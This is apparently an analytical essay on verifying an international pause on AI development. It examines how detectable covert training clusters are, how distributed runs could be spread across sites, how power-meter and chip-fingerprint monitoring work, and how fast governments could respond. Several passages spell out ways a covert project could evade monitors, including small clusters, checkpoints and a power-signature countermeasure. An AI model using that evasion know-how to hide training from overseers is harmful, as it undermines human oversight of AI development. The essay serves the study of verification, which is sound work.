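Assembling the cluster requires deliveries, building work and cooling equipment. Once the cluster is running, it draws a large, steady supply of power and turns nearly all of it into heat. Failures could stop a cluster of 100,000 H100s about every half hour, so the site would need technicians on hand and probably a regular supply of spare parts.

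A longer run raises the chance of discovery mainly by leaving time for new events, such as an employee deciding to talk, an inspection, or a purchase that someone traces. Repeated satellite images add less, because a building looks much the same in March as in January, and an analyst who overlooked it once may well overlook it again. A run of 146 days leaves time for five times as many new events as a run of 29 days. However, the faster run needs five times the chips, which makes it easier to find.

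### How small a hidden cluster could be

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten judged that outsiders could mostly detect clusters down to about 10,000 H100e if nobody tried to hide them. With active concealment, they say, nobody can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though a cluster of 100,000, the size of the reference cluster, would be difficult to hide.

The limit of 10,000 comes mainly from cooling. A cluster of that size draws about 10 megawatts but fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array of towers beside such a small building looks unusual from above. In one test, a program that searched satellite images detected every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

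Power records are of limited use in finding a covert cluster, because a search would produce a long list of mostly innocent sites. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount, and smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady loads.

A smaller cluster is harder to find, but it normally has to run for longer, which partly offsets this by giving searchers more time. The table compares detectability with training time. Its last column assumes that the project has a checkpoint supplying 90% of the work and that a year of better algorithms has cut the remaining work by two-thirds.

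| Cluster size (H100e) | Without concealment | With active concealment | Reference run | With checkpoint and better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but not ruled out | 146 days | 5 days |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable | Not ruled out | 4 years | 49 days |
| 1,000 | Much harder to detect | Harder still | 40 years | 16 months |

A project that has to train from scratch needs either a cluster large enough that others may well find it or a run that takes years. With the checkpoint and the better algorithms, a project can finish in seven weeks on 10,000 H100e, a cluster small enough that it might escape notice.

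These size limits are uncertain. The figure of 10,000 rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't estimate how long a search would take, so their limits don't directly give the chance of discovery within a given window.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends prioritising chip tracking over searching for buildings, partly because small sites are hard to spot. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. More than 80% of data centre power in 2024 went to non-AI work, so inspectors who visited every large site would waste most of their visits, but AI chips come from fewer than 20 factories. Each year's new chips also deliver about 1.6 times as much computation per watt as the previous year's, so chips a year newer could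 match the reference cluster's speed while drawing about 44 megawatts instead of 70, not counting cooling and other equipment. This efficiency gain matters less for a project that can't get new chips.

Chip tracking can also make the warning longer than the window itself, because inspectors may notice missing chips before anyone has started to assemble them into a cluster.

### Training split across sites

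A project might also spread one training run over many small sites connected by the internet. Rahman (2026) simulated such runs in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and concluded that limits on the size of unregistered clusters would not be enough to prevent them. The simulation extrapolates far beyond published runs of this kind, the largest of which used $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about a thousandth of the reference run.

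MIRI, where Rahman works, has changed its draft treaty in response. The draft already required parties to register any set of chips faster than 16 H100s. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), they would now also have to register any set with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this change would nearly double the cost of a secret distributed run at frontier scale and require five times as many sites.

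More sites mean more leases, more visits by technicians and more people who know something. Suppose each of 1,000 sites had only a 0.1% chance of discovery in a given month. The chance that someone would find at least one of them that month would be

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the sites are independent. But it shows why splitting a run across sites doesn't necessarily make it safer for the cheat. MIRI expects tens of thousands of sites and says such an operation is highly unlikely to stay secret, given a thorough initial chip count, whistleblower protection and short-notice inspections. This seems plausible, though MIRI is defending its own treaty and gives no measured detection rate.

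However, Rahman points out that a regulator who found one site might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger training run. Inspectors would then need more time to find the other sites, and the run could continue while they looked.

A distributed project also has to choose how long to run. Finishing quickly takes more hardware and more sites, while a long run gives whistleblowers and inspectors more time. Rahman expects that some evaders, including those training the most capable models, would choose long runs. Under a treaty that slowed progress to 50% a year for algorithms, 6% for hardware and 3% for budgets, the formula from *The longest training run* gives a limit of

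$$\frac{1}{\ln 1.5 + \ln 1.06 + \ln 1.03} \approx 2.0 \text{ years}$$

So a treaty that slows research may also lengthen the runs that cheats find worthwhile, and with them the time for detection.

### Monitoring declared chips

If a government diverts a declared cluster, inspectors at least know where to look. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies whether a power meter outside the operator's control could reveal the diversion.

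In each step of training, the chips first calculate, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange results, which takes less. A step often lasts about a second, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls at roughly that pace. Power draw has no such regular cycle when a site runs a finished model for many users. In simulations where the operator made no attempt to hide, the method detected training in at least 96% of five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1%.

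A 1% error rate on five-minute recordings would produce about three false alarms a day at every innocent site, so Kimpson and colleagues combined evidence from many recordings. They tested this method against the most effective countermeasure they had found. It caught 44% of the runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per site. If a real meter did as well, inspectors would usually discover a diverted reference run on its first day, with about 145 days left.

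But in 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the recordings provided no growing evidence of training, so this test would not have flagged them however long it continued. A longer run improves the odds of detection only if each observation has some chance of revealing the training.

But in a small experiment, the countermeasure increased the computation needed to reach the same result by 93%. If it did the same in the reference run, training would take 282 days instead of 146, which would give every other detection method more time.

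All of this comes from simulated power data. Harmless jobs with a regular cycle could also set off the alarm, and a site that is allowed to do some training would show the same rhythm. The meter does not help with a cluster that nobody knows about.

The idea of matching inspections to the length of a run is older. In 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed that each declared chip record a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory at random moments, about once every ten days. Inspectors would regularly examine a random sample of chips and check the fingerprints against the owner's records of its training runs. To catch a forbidden run with probability $P$, the number of chips they must examine over the whole run is

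$$n = \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln\left(1 - \frac{N}{C}\left(1-e^{-fT_m}\right)\right)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips in the forbidden run, $C$ the number of declared chips, $f$ the number of fingerprints a chip records per day and $T_m$ the number of days between inspection rounds. The inner bracket is the chance that a chip in the run has recorded at least one fingerprint since the last round. That chance is 95% with 0.1 fingerprints a day and 30 days between rounds.

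Suppose the reference run uses 100,000 out of 10 million declared H100s. For a 90% chance of catching it, inspectors need to examine about 241 chips during the 146 days, or 1.7 a day. If the cheat used half as many chips for twice as long, each inspection would be half as likely to find one of them, but there would be twice as many inspections, so the chance would remain about 90%. The 2023 proposal likewise found that lengthening a run improved a cheat's odds by less than 5%.

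Doing less computation helps the cheat much more. At the same 1.7 inspections a day, inspectors would have only a 7% chance of discovering a run of 49 days on 10,000 chips, because it uses a thirtieth of the chip-days. Better algorithms and checkpoints reduce the computation needed, so they weaken random inspections even if every chip is on the register.

Inspectors could catch a run before it ended by examining chips continuously and aiming to detect runs a fraction of the forbidden size. Detecting large runs would require a modest staff. The proposal estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch 10 million chips for runs of around $10^{25}$ FLOP, compared with the 280 the IAEA employed in 2021. But inspectors can sample only chips they know about, and many older chips lack the security features the scheme requires.

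### Gan's model of a pause

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled how the time available for a response affects whether two rivals can keep an agreement to stop making their AI more capable. In the model, published in November 2026, one rival is six months behind the other, and one of them may secretly continue.

Suppose the follower cheats. It advances through its own research and by copying what the leader already knows. At first, 81% of its progress comes from copying. As the gap narrows, there is less left to copy, so the follower needs 12 months to make up a gap of six. The leader must restart its own development before the follower catches up. Gan therefore defines the response window as

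$$w = T_{\text{catch}} - \ell$$

where $T_{\text{catch}}$ is the catch-up time and $\ell$ is the time the leader needs to restart.

The catch-up time shrinks during the pause, from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Neither country's AI improves, but both keep installing chips, and total computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later can therefore do research faster and takes less time to reach the leader's frozen level. If the follower's research capacity didn't grow, the catch-up time would be somewhat longer than 12 months and stay the same throughout the pause.

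Monitoring produces findings at random, at an average rate of $m$ a month. The chance of at least one finding within the response window is

$$1 - e^{-mw}$$

To model the decision to cheat, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement. A country gets 3.2 if it cheats successfully. If it is caught in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0 from the resulting race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time is about 32%, since $0.32 \times 1.0 + 0.68 \times 3.2 \approx 2.5$. Reaching that chance within a 12-month window takes about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

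Monitoring also costs something. Each country gains $2.5 - 1.0 = 1.5$ from cooperating instead of racing, and it will not spend more than that on monitoring. At the assumed cost of 27 for each finding per month, the most that both will pay for is $1.5/27 \approx 0.056$ findings a month. As the window shrinks, the rate needed to deter cheating approaches this limit and then exceeds it:

| Months since the pause began | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Within the limit of 0.056? |
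|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The two rates become equal 18.9 months into the pause, when the window is 6.9 months long. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but neither country would consider it worthwhile.

The date depends heavily on the assumptions. Cooperation would hold until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, and would never start if monitoring cost twice as much. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

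Gan calls the inputs illustrative and says that some of the payoffs aren't based on evidence, so the 18.9 months are not a forecast for any treaty. The 12-month catch-up time also isn't comparable to the reference run's 146 days, because it measures how long a country would need to reach a fixed frontier, not the length of one training run.

The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. With the same inputs, a leader that waited through the whole 36-month pause would be overtaken but would still reach the most advanced level of AI first. The shrinking window is less alarming if only that final level matters.

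However, the limit on monitoring may be too high because it is based only on resources. War on the Rocks points out that closer monitoring can also expose secrets, such as how quickly a state can mobilise its chips or which data centres do military work. A government might therefore refuse monitoring even if it has ample resources for it.

Deterrence is also a much lower standard than prevention. With a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Raising that chance to 90% over 12 months would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what the two countries in the example would pay for.

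### The odds over a shorter run

The same formula shows how much a shorter run reduces the chance of detection. The table keeps the rate at 0.032 findings a month and then gives the rate needed for a 90% chance:

| Time available | Chance of detection at 0.032 findings a month | Findings a month needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 32% | 0.19 |
| 266 days (120 of assembly, 146 of training) | 24% | 0.26 |
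| 146 days (reference run) | 14% | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 9% | 0.77 |
| 49 days | 5% | 1.4 |

The last row shows the run on 10,000 H100e with a 90% checkpoint and a threefold gain from algorithms. Monitoring just good enough to deter a cheat who needed 12 months would miss this run 19 times out of 20. To have a 90% chance of catching it, monitoring would have to produce findings about 45 times as often, or every three weeks on average.

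Counting assembly time improves the searchers' odds somewhat. If assembly took 120 days for this cluster too, they would have 169 days and a 16% chance of finding it at the lower rate. A cluster a tenth of the size might take less time to assemble, though.

The formula unrealistically treats every project as equally visible. A cluster of 100,000 H100e probably produces more findings a month than one of 10,000, so the difference between the reference run and the 49-day run could be larger than the table shows. The rate of 0.032 is the minimum that deters cheating in an invented example, and a determined search by several intelligence agencies might achieve a much higher one.

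### From a finding to a response

After a finding, the parties have to confirm that it is real, decide what to do and then do it. Each step uses up some of the remaining time.

Confirmation matters because, when violations are rare, many of the alarms from even a good test are false. Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 declared sites, one of which is secretly training a forbidden model. With the 87% detection rate and 0.1% false-alarm rate from the power-meter simulations, they should expect an average of 0.87 correct alarms and about one false alarm. Any given alarm would be slightly more likely to be false than true, so it would justify a visit but hardly a military strike.

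Inspectors could visit a declared site quickly, and the remedy could be simple. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if all chips are in monitored facilities, the operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. At an undeclared site, inspectors need either a right of entry that the state respects or evidence strong enough to convince other states without a visit. A state that refuses entry gives other states a reason for suspicion but gains time.

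Published estimates of response times are scarce. The one-year goal for Iran's breakout time covered detection and every stage of the response together. Gan tries assumed delays in restarting development. Cooperation ends at month 14.8 with a one-month delay and at month 10.9 with a two-month delay, instead of at month 18.9.

Governments have taken from days to years to act against a secret nuclear or missile site after its discovery. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, and the UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran in December 2006, after years of inspections and negotiations. In October 1962, Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba eight days after an American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites there, and the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw the missiles six days later. The American government acted quickly because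 it had clear photographs, forces nearby and no need to wait for an international body, but it also came close to nuclear war.

Sanctions that took as long as those on Iran would be unlikely to stop a training run of 146 days, let alone 49, once it had begun. They might still deter cheating or punish it afterwards.

A government can restart development without anyone's permission, but this doesn't stop the covert project. It protects the responding country's position by giving up the restraint that the agreement was for. The threat to restart may also not be believable. When Gan uses the much higher risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which an immediate race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader prefers waiting to restarting until about six months of safety research have been done. With these risks and the original monitoring cost, cooperation holds only from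 month 6.1 to month 10.4.

Force can stop a cluster within hours of a decision to attack, but only if the attacker knows where the cluster is. A training run spread over many sites has no single target. Even if the chips are destroyed, the project could get more and resume training from a checkpoint stored elsewhere. An attack on another nuclear power's data centre could also start a war far worse than most violations would justify.

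### Preparing responses in advance

If a response takes $r$ months, a finding is useful only if it arrives at least $r$ months before the model is ready. For a window of $W$ months, the chance of a useful finding is

$$1 - e^{-m(W-r)}$$

The next table shows how many findings a month the parties would need for a 90% chance of discovering the project in time:

| Window | Response takes 7 days | Response takes 30 days | Response takes 90 days |
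|---|---|---|---|
| 266 days | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 146 days | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.3 |
| 49 days | 1.7 | 3.7 | Impossible |

Cutting the response time from 30 days to seven reduces the monitoring needed by about a tenth if the window is 266 days, and by more than half if it is 49 days. A slow response is therefore tolerable when training takes many months, but as the window shrinks, a faster response becomes as valuable as a large improvement in detection.

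Governments can do much of the slow work in advance. War on the Rocks suggests that the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences are. They could also set a deadline for letting inspectors into a suspected site, and treat a refusal as a breach in itself. MIRI's draft treaty presumes the worst about unauthorised training, so the parties would not have to agree on the project's purpose before they acted.

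Fixing every response in advance is risky because some findings will be wrong. An automatic strike after a false alarm would be a disaster, and even an automatic restart of development could end an agreement that both sides were keeping. It seems sensible to automate steps that do little harm and can be reversed, such as an inspection or a temporary shutdown of a declared site, and to leave force to a deliberate decision.

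Preparation can't help if the training run is shorter than the fastest response the parties are willing to use. If they need 60 days to respond and training takes 49, they have to find the project at least 11 days before training starts. The agreement would then have to let them act on missing chips or an undeclared cluster, without waiting for evidence of training.
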